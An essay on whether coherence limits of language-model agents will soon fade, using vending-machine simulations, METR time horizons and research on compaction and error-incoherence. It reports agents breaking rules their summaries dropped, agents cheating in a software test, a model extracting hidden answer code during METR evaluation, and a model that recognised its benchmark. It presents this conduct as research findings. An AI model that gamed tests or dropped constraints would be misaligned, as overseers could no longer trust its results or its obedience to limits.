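# Are the coherence limits of language-model agents a passing obstacle for research on cooperation?

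## What coherence limits are and why they matter for studying cooperation

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it chooses actions over many steps. Researchers put groups of these agents into simulated towns and shared fisheries to find out whether they keep agreements or exploit one another. This behaviour can take hundreds of steps to appear, and in that time an agent may lose track of its own situation. An agent's coherence limit is the length of run beyond which this often happens. Researchers can treat these limits as a nuisance if they are about to disappear, but if they persist, much of what looks like selfishness in these experiments may instead be the result of agents losing track of their situation.

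### How an agent carries its past

A language model by itself takes in text and produces a continuation, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent can therefore remember only what its program includes in the text for the current call. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses about the simplest kind of agent, a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools, given its objective and the results of earlier passes. The agent ran a simulated vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. On each pass, the model received the last 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). It could see anything older only if it had saved it in a scratchpad or a database and then looked it up. Models didn't always do the second step, and one of the better ones in the test wrote itself long daily summaries but never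 retrieved any of them.

The amount of text a model can take into account at once is its context window. The software around the model, which supplies its memory, tools and summaries, is the scaffold (some authors say "harness"). Even a very large window would not solve the whole problem. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes window size, which is a property of the model, from the number of steps a job needs, which is a property of the job, and from memory that lasts across steps and sessions, which is a property of the whole system. A scaffold can fit a very long job into a short window by summarising heavily, and a model with a very large window can still start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Models also recall material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end, which *Memory for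 Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) counts among the limits of keeping memory in the window.

When the history no longer fits in the context window, most scaffolds use compaction, which means prompting the model to summarise its work so far, discarding the history and continuing from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined what these summaries preserve. In one test, agents had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules: no copying the original, no internet, and no submission that merely wraps or derives from it. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The loss compounds because each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that has been dropped does not return. Some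 of the increase may also reflect which models ran long enough to need a tenth summary.

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, and found that summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what not to touch. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, even if it then does something it was told not to do. An agent can also reread its files to see what it has built, while a prohibition that someone typed an hour ago may exist only in the conversation being summarized.

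This matters directly for cooperation. An agent in a simulated fishery can check the fish stock again whenever it likes, but a promise it made to another agent in round 12 is much more like the "don't touch" instruction. The promise limits what the agent may do, it may be recorded only in the conversation, and the agent can keep fishing without remembering it.

Coherence means acting over a long run in ways that fit the agent's goal, its situation and its own earlier actions. A derailment is a sudden loss of coherence, after which the agent no longer pursues its task sensibly and rarely recovers. Some of the vending-machine agents derailed after misreading a delivery schedule. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour during a run that the agent was not instructed to make. It is harder to spot than derailment because no single step looks wrong. It is also harder to distinguish from what cooperation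 researchers hope to see, because a group that slowly works out a norm of its own is also changing its behaviour without being instructed to.

### Why cooperation takes many rounds

Research on cooperation mostly concerns social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and with the usual payoffs the row player receives:

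| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Playing a hundred rounds does not help if both players know that the hundredth is the last. Both will defect in that round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) avoids this problem by leaving the number of rounds open, with some probability after each round that the same two players will meet again.

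Call that probability δ, and suppose both players follow the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. A player who goes on cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once. From then on the other player never cooperates again, the best available reply to that is to defect as well, and so every later round pays P:

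T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A player who defects gains 2 extra points in the current round and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 1/2 there is exactly one later round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel.

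The same probability determines the average length of a game. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is the sum of these, 1/(1 − δ). A game lasts two rounds on average when δ is 1/2, and 100 when δ is 0.99. Individual games vary widely around that average. When δ is 0.99, half of them are over by round 69, and about one in twenty reaches round 300.

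Experiments can need hundreds of rounds, even though two on average are enough to meet the condition for cooperation, because the condition shows only that cooperation *can* hold between players who already expect it of each other. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Which of the two a pair ends up in is an empirical matter, and for human players it depends a good deal on experience. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who each played a series of repeated games, and estimated how often people cooperate in the opening round under one set of payoffs. In people's first game, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased cooperation only from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change increased it from 20% to 81%. An experimenter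 who had stopped after one game would have concluded that the prospect of future dealings hardly matters. Fifteen games at the higher probability take about 140 rounds. People remember that experience, but an agent whose model does not change during the run has to keep it in its context window or its stored notes.

Even on a small scale, agents need a record of past behavior to reciprocate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a continuation probability of 0.99 that the agents knew. The researchers note that most earlier studies of language models in repeated games stopped at ten rounds or fewer. When the agents could not see earlier rounds, they mostly defected, and in two of the games they hardly cooperated at all. Showing them just the last two rounds raised cooperation sharply for most of the models.

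Reputation takes longer still, because it involves people or agents who seldom meet. With random pairing, any two agents in a population of ten meet about once every nine rounds. In a population of a hundred, they meet about once every 99 rounds, so each pair meets roughly once in a 100-round run, and an agent that punishes cheats has to learn about them from others. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys models of this situation and stresses that the extent of cooperation depends on what information members have, who interacts with whom, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. If an agent loses its record of who cheated whom, this unintentionally changes the experiment's information structure.

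The case for long runs is plausible for norms and institutions, but the evidence is thinner. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that drift, coalitions and governance appear only over time. They ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days, whereas an earlier project with agents in Minecraft had run for four hours. The outcomes ranged from orderly self-government to the death of every inhabitant. But the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and one was extinct within four days, so the study supports running simulations for days instead of hours more strongly than it supports any particular longer duration.

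The number of rounds is also an imperfect measure of how much a run strains an agent. One round of a prisoner's dilemma is a line of text, and Liu and colleagues never showed their agents more than the last 80 rounds, so the history fitted easily in context even in 500-round games. The town simulation gives each agent more than 120 tools, live news and conversations with neighbours, and a single day there can produce far more text than a whole matrix game. Coherence limits are most severe in these rich settings, which also most resemble real deployments.

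### Confusion or choice

Suppose five agents share a lake. In round 1 they agree that each will take at most ten tonnes of fish per round, and they all keep to this for 299 rounds. In round 300, one agent takes fourteen tonnes.

The agent may have had the agreement in its context and decided that four extra tonnes were worth more than the others' goodwill. Or the scaffold may have compacted the history some rounds earlier into a summary that kept the state of the boat, the price of fish and the size of the stock, but left out the quota. The log records a catch of fourteen tonnes in round 300 either way. If the agent knew about the quota, the run is evidence about its disposition, meaning what it tends to choose when it understands its situation, and the remedy might be sanctions or different training. If the summary left out the quota, the run is evidence about the scaffold's memory, and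 restating the quota every fifty rounds might fix the problem.

The problem gets worse in round 301 if the other four agents play anything like grim trigger, because they then start overfishing too, and their defections are coherent responses to what they saw. One lost line of text can thus lead to a collapse in which nearly every recorded defection is deliberate. Incoherence can also look like cooperation. An agent that never exceeds the quota may have a cooperative disposition, or it may have settled into repeating its last catch without registering that it could take more.

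Both explanations occur in practice. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models and found that they never broke a rule while it was in view, but did so in 30% of cases after a single summary of the history. In the software-rebuilding test, Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules could not explain why agents started to cheat. Counting violations alone would not have established either result. Chen had to run the same request with and without the summary, and Salle and colleagues had to know what was in the context and when. Some cooperation researchers now build such a comparison into their experiments. For example, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, distinguish agents that fail to help from agents that are not competent at the task.

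### Three meanings of "transient"

Models improve quickly, so one might naturally call coherence limits a transient obstacle. That phrase can mean at least three different claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

One claim is that single agents will soon stay coherent for as long as experiments need. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, presenting a method for managing context that is meant to let an agent work indefinitely without losing coherence. Salle and colleagues provide milder evidence. In their study, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on a research task after many summaries, while the newer GPT-5.4 did not, even after sixteen or more.

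Another is that whole populations will stay coherent. This is harder to achieve, since one confused member can set off the rest, as at the lake. Results from testing an agent among copies of itself also may not carry over to a mixed population, whose agents run on different underlying models. Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on the same model behaved differently in a mixed town than in a town where every agent ran on that model.

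The remaining claim, which is about the research rather than the agents, is that findings about degradation will stop applying to the systems in use. A conclusion's claim currency is how far it still holds after the models and tools behind it have been replaced. One study found that a summary drops about one rule in three, but this average covers very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. Because the models varied so much, the average may be a poor guide to next year's models. It could also stay accurate for years wherever people keep using older or cheaper models.

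Researchers can respond to coherence limits in three broad ways. They can work around the limits with shorter runs or with scaffolds that keep important facts in the agent's context. They can study incoherence in its own right, as a risk of the multi-agent systems that companies deploy. Or they can postpone long experiments until more capable models make them easier to run.

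## How fast single agents are becoming more coherent

In early 2025, an agent running on the best available model stopped making sales from a simulated vending machine after 102 days on average. By late 2026, the leading agents could run a harder version of the same business for a simulated year without slowing down. This is the most direct evidence that single agents are staying coherent for longer. The rate of improvement is harder to determine because the best-known measures of progress also depend on skill, and a model can get better at a job without staying coherent for longer.

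### The vending-machine tests

Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench so that no single step would be difficult. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep its vending machine in place. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. Each model had five attempts, and the score was net worth, which was cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

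Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean of $2,218. The one human who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet's worst run finished with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that derailed.

Derailments usually began with something trivial. A supplier emailed an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its sub-agent, a second model that handled the physical work, to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent sent its supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.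 An o3-mini agent typed out its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered. One that did, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent, had declared its business dead by message 245 and went back to work more than 800 messages later, after noticing the date on an old delivery email.

One obvious possible reason for a model to stop selling is that its context window has filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. This figure usually gets too much weight, because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and would not have filled its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that might not mean much, since a model that lets simulated days pass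 quickly will have high values for both.

Their other evidence is better. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, which suggests that the agents weren't failing because they forgot things. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full and its input had stopped growing, so a growing input probably wasn't overloading it. More likely, the agents misread something and then reacted badly to the misreading. Better models could fix that without more memory, which is one reason to expect progress.

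Andon Labs, the company where Backlund and Petersson built the test, replaced it with a harder one in November 2025. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent still starts with $500, but it has to keep going for a full simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. Only the bank balance at the end counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and models write 60 to 100 million tokens in the course of one. These are some of the models that have held the top score in the single-player version (a separate one, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents in competition), with averages over five runs:

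| Leading in | Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The November 2026 figure comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. So the best score tripled in a year, but it is still well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, according to the research group Epoch AI.

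An agent could keep perfect track of its business all year and still end up with $16,000 because it haggles badly, so the gap shouldn't be read as missing coherence. Andon Labs reports that the top models find good prices and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of degradation. In the original test, every model's daily tool use fell sharply after about 120 days. Tool use is a cruder measure than money, but it is closer to coherence, and by that measure the leading agents no longer reach a limit within the year. Some of the improvement comes from the scaffold, since Vending-Bench 2 also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders.

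People who use these models for other work report much longer runs. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written after more than 20 billion tokens of use, reports that GPT-6 Astra stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. One billion tokens is 40 times the length of an original Vending-Bench run. This is an impression from early users, not a measurement, and coding agents can reread their files, unlike an agent keeping a promise.

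### When the newer model does worse

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores and gets a gain of $822 a month. But record scores can only rise, so the line leaves out the many new models that scored below their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored well below Opus 4.7. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and paid suppliers roughly double the prices Opus 4.7 would have negotiated. Those are lapses of judgment that could cost a business money even in one afternoon. Other faults look more like an agent losing track of its work. It often left the machine mostly empty, rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

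Andon Labs then reran Opus 4.8 with its reasoning effort lowered from "Max" to "High", and the model did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. At Max, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context sooner and caused more than twice as many compactions. The company hypothesizes that the extra thinking made the agent lose some of its memory. If that is right, a model can become less coherent over a long run because it thinks harder at each step. The hypothesis doesn't obviously extend to the next model, Claude Fable 5, which finished well below Opus 4.7 regardless of reasoning effort in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

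The pattern continued in the autumn. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. With five or six runs per model, some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, but each has a margin of error of more than $1,000 on the leaderboard.

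Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. 新智元 relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognised the benchmark and even recalled how the paper sets demand for each product. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result, and the model's memory was also weak. Recognising the test gave the model, in one sense, a better grasp of its situation than its rivals had, but it may have earned less as a result.

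Frontier models as a group are improving quickly, but that trend is weak evidence of how well any particular release will perform. The newest model is therefore not necessarily the safest choice for a long experiment.

### METR's time horizon

The other widely cited measure asks how long a task a model can complete. The research nonprofit METR maintains a set of software and research tasks, 228 of them in version 1.1, and assigns each one the time that a skilled person needs for it. Models attempt the tasks, and their success rate falls as the human time goes up. For each model, a logistic curve describes the fall:

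P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve is at 80%, and it is always shorter than h.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In version 1.1, the doubling time for the whole period is nearly the same, at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it is only 131 days, which is the source of the commonly quoted four months. Counting only from 2024, it is 89 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later.

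Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The earlier version of the test gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, compared with 131 days in the new one. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The interval around the new estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, so progress since 2023 looks faster than the long-run trend in any case, but the exact doubling time depends partly on which tasks are in the test.

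The bigger difficulty is with the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the times for the other 26 are estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 literally, because the models have nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. METR itself warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The result still surprised Cotra, whose median forecast in January 2026 had been 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already felt much too conservative.

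Cheating has made the time horizons of the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon is long if such runs count as successes, but much shorter if they count as failures. Counting them as failures is misleading about coherence, because an agent that plans a way around the rules and carries it out has not lost track of what it is doing.

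METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did less well where success takes judgment. METR staff asked them to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. A seven-month or four-month doubling time therefore applies to work that a computer can check. Nobody has established a doubling time for keeping up a bargain with a neighbour, and there may not be one that resembles the figure for code.

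A 12-hour horizon means that a model completes half of the tasks that would take a *person* 12 hours. The model itself may need 40 minutes or two days for such a task. A horizon can grow because a model has learned to solve harder problems, even if it can't run any longer before it derails.

An agent's time horizon can differ greatly from how long it stays coherent, as the vending machine test shows. The human participant in the original test got through 67 simulated days in five hours, so a simulated year is about 27 hours of human work. Opus 4.6 finished such a year with a healthy average profit, when its horizon on METR's tasks was only about 12 hours. The 500-round games that Liu and colleagues ran show a difference in the other direction. If a person needs ten seconds per decision, the whole game is less than an hour and a half of work, well within the horizon of any recent leading model.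 But the game also gives the agent 500 separate chances to make a mistake, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

### What small gains in accuracy do

A simple calculation shows how slips add up. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the run. The chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ. To find the longest run that the agent completes with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

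n = ln s / ln p

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A small gain on a test of single steps can greatly lengthen the run. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as long, a point Sinha and colleagues made in 2025 in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, ln p is very nearly −(1 − p), so the length of the run depends only on the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the run. Run length can therefore grow exponentially without dramatic improvements in capability at each step, as long as the error rate keeps halving. If METR's tasks were chains of equal steps, a four-month doubling time would mean that the error rate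 halves every four months.

In a 500-round game, an agent that is 99% accurate per round has a 0.7% chance of playing without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 61%. This may be why changing the model can make an experiment that looked hopeless seem routine. To have an even chance of completing 3,000 steps without a mistake in a year of running a vending machine, an agent would need to be about 99.98% accurate per step.

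None of the three assumptions is quite true. The Gemini agent that came back after 800 messages shows that a mistake need not be fatal, and agents that catch their own errors will last longer than the formula predicts. But errors shorten a run when each one makes the next more likely, as seemed to happen with the Haiku agent's threats and their shrinking deadlines. How much harm a mistake does also depends on the setting. At the lake, one agent's mistake could provoke a reaction from every other agent.

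### Is the failure rate constant?

The same reasoning works in continuous time. If an agent is equally likely to fail in any given minute, however long it has already been running, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. With a half-life of h, its chance of still being on course at time t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents might behave this way. If they do, one number would be enough to describe how often an agent derails in runs of any length. For example, a researcher who knew that half of all runs derail by round 400 could calculate that about 8% derail by round 50.

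It also makes a prediction that we can test with METR's figures, using human working time in place of running time. Setting S(t) = 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every model. In 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, collected METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5 and o3. The February 2026 estimates for Opus 4.6 were about 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, and the table also allows for Cotra's March figure of 12 hours.

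| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 to 14.5 h | 3.9 to 4.7 h | about 1 h | 0.07 to 0.08 |

All three ratios are too low for a constant failure rate, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 is too low by a factor of about four. With a half-life of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 should fail on about 6% of one-hour tasks, but the reported figures imply 20%. If it failed on 20% of one-hour tasks at a constant rate, its half-life would be 3.1 hours, and it would succeed on 7% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%. Opus 4.6 therefore does worse on short tasks, relative to long ones, than a constant failure rate predicts.

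Noise could account for some of this. At the bottom of Cotra's interval, a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, the predicted 80% horizon is 1.7 hours, which is not so far from one hour. The two horizons also come from a single fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements, and their ratio, 4^(−1/β), depends only on the curve's slope β. A ratio of 0.32 needs a β of about 1.2, and Opus 4.6 has one between 0.5 and 0.6. A handful of long tasks with guessed human times could flatten a curve that much. But o3 and GPT-5 also fell short of their predicted 80% horizons, and they did so at much shorter horizons, where METR has more tasks and better timings.

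If the gap is real, one explanation is that tasks differ in kind as well as in length. Opus 4.6 might be unable to do 16.5% of the tasks, whatever their length, and fail at a constant rate on the rest, with a half-life of 16.2 hours. Its success rate would then be 0.835 × 2^(−1/16.2) = 80% at one hour and 0.835 × 2^(−12/16.2) = 50% at twelve, as reported. Two numbers can't confirm a model with two free parameters, so this is only an illustration. But if it were right, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of over five hours, rather than one, on the tasks it can do at all. Most of its failures on short tasks would come from lack of skill, and a social dilemma with simple moves might not require the missing skills.

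The other explanation is that the failure rate really falls during a run. Agents may be most at risk early on, before they have worked out how their environment behaves. This fits Gemini 1.5 Flash, which collapsed within a few days without a sale in four of its five runs in the original Vending-Bench and did well in the fifth. If this is common, long runs are safer than a half-life suggests, but only for agents that get through the beginning.

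METR's pooled results can't separate these explanations, because each task has one length. Researchers could separate them by running the same agent on the same vending machine many times, recording the day on which each run derails, and checking whether the daily rate of derailment rises, falls or stays level. Five runs per model are far too few to show this. Andon Labs calculates that each year-long run of GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, so a hundred runs would cost $81,000.

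## Why incoherence could persist on harder tasks and in larger populations

The vending-machine records come from one agent doing a job that changes little from one model to the next. As agents improve, cooperation researchers will probably give them harder tasks and put more of them together. Either change could bring incoherence back, even though the individual models are better.

### Mistakes that vary between attempts

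A model that answers the same hard question a hundred times can go wrong in two ways. It may give one wrong answer every time, as if it held a mistaken belief, or it may give several different answers, as if it were guessing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the mixture changes as tasks get harder. They used a standard way of splitting a model's average error:

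error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. One model picks A 40% of the time and B the other 60%. A second model also picks A 40% of the time but spreads its wrong answers evenly over B, C and D. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and use squared distances. The first model has a bias² of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 and a variance of 0.48. The second has a bias² of 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and a variance of 0.72. Their accuracy is the same and so is their total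 error, 1.2, but error-incoherence is 40% for the first model and 60% for the second. (The paper's main results use a logarithmic version of the split. The squared version gave a similar picture.)

This is narrower than coherence over a long run, because it compares separate attempts at one task. An agent could choose a different plan on every attempt and still carry out each plan faithfully.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs that an agent had to fix, and safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally drew at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, and for the software bugs it rose with the number of actions.

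Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the pattern might show only that they guess when a question is too hard for them. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that long reasoning *causes* the error-incoherence. Perhaps only one or two of the possible answers to a question have a short plausible justification, while long reasoning can end up supporting almost any of them. In that case, the error-incoherence comes partly from the questions.

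### Whether larger models help

The main evidence on the effect of model size comes from Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell with size on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the paper describes as noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias shrank faster than variance. Suppose, for illustration, that bias² starts at 8 and variance at 2, and that each increase in size divides bias² by ten and variance by four. After two increases, bias² is 0.08 and variance is 0.125. Error-incoherence has risen from 20% to 61%, even though variance has fallen to a sixteenth of its original value.

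So a model can become more "incoherent" on this measure while becoming more reliable. The forum user RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, giving the example of a model with tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller. The model hardly ever errs, but nearly all of its error counts as incoherence.

On pass-or-fail tasks the problem is worse than RobertM's example suggests. If an agent passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then

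p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p,

which is just the success rate. An agent that keeps to its fishing quota in 99 rounds out of 100 gets a score of 99%, and an agent that never keeps to it gets 0%. A rise in error-incoherence among better models may therefore mean only that they are better. The finding about length is safer from this criticism, because models succeed less often on longer tasks. If the tests in each group were equally hard, that would push the score down, and the researchers saw it go up.

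RobertM also disputes the paper's summary of its results on model size. By RobertM's reading, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, the error-incoherence of Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

In a reply under the post, one of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the result about length as their most robust. They still expect that scale alone won't remove incoherent errors. According to a further reply in the discussion, AI companies work to reduce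 the total error and don't specifically try to control how it divides between bias and variance.

That is a fair defence of the measure, but cooperation researchers mostly care about the total number of mistakes. On a task of fixed difficulty, better models make fewer mistakes of both kinds, even if the proportions change. The paper's result is a concern only if people keep giving models tasks near the limit of what they can do. A repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't get harder as models improve, but a simulated town probably does, because more capable agents will write longer laws and strike more complicated bargains that they then have to keep track of.

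### Averaging the scatter away

Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance but does not change bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size. In the example with four options, averaging eight answers from the second model would cut its variance from 0.72 to 0.09. Bias² would stay at 0.48, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to 16%.

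An agent can't average whole runs, because it can't undo actions such as a payment or a punch. It could still sample several decisions before each move and go with the majority. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested this kind of voting on a task that involved listing hazard codes for seven chemical substances. The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models. But one model's failures all came from a single substance and another's came from three, and two such sets would have no substance in common four times in seven by chance alone, so the result is weak evidence that different models fail on different things.

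Voting works much less well when the voters fail together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a simple model in which, with probability ρ, all the voters share one fate, and otherwise they fail independently. If each voter errs with probability p, then

P(vote fails) = ρp + (1 − ρ)P(independent vote fails).

If five voters each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote fails about once in 100,000 decisions. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is only 0.1, it fails about once in 1,000.

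For the kind of confusion that matters at the lake, ρ could be close to 1. If the scaffold has dropped the quota from the summary, all five samples are generated without it and may well all choose to overfish. The mistake would then appear as bias, even though the agent is confused. An agent that understands its situation can also produce variance, by deliberately mixing its moves so that rivals can't predict them. The scatter across repeated runs therefore doesn't show whether a defection came from confusion or from disposition.

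### From one agent to a population

If every agent in a group has the same half-life h and agents derail independently, the chance that all N of them are still coherent at time t is the product of N factors of 2^(−t/h):

P(no agent has derailed) = 2^(−Nt/h)

If ten agents each have a half-life of 30 days before derailing, each has a 71% chance of completing a 15-day run. The chance that all ten complete it is 2^(−5), or 3%. There is a 50% chance that at least one derails within the first three days.

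That sounds hopeless for long experiments, but a few derailed agents may not matter. The chance that at least six of the ten are intact on day 15 is 86%. Whether adding agents makes things better or worse depends on how many of them the outcome needs:

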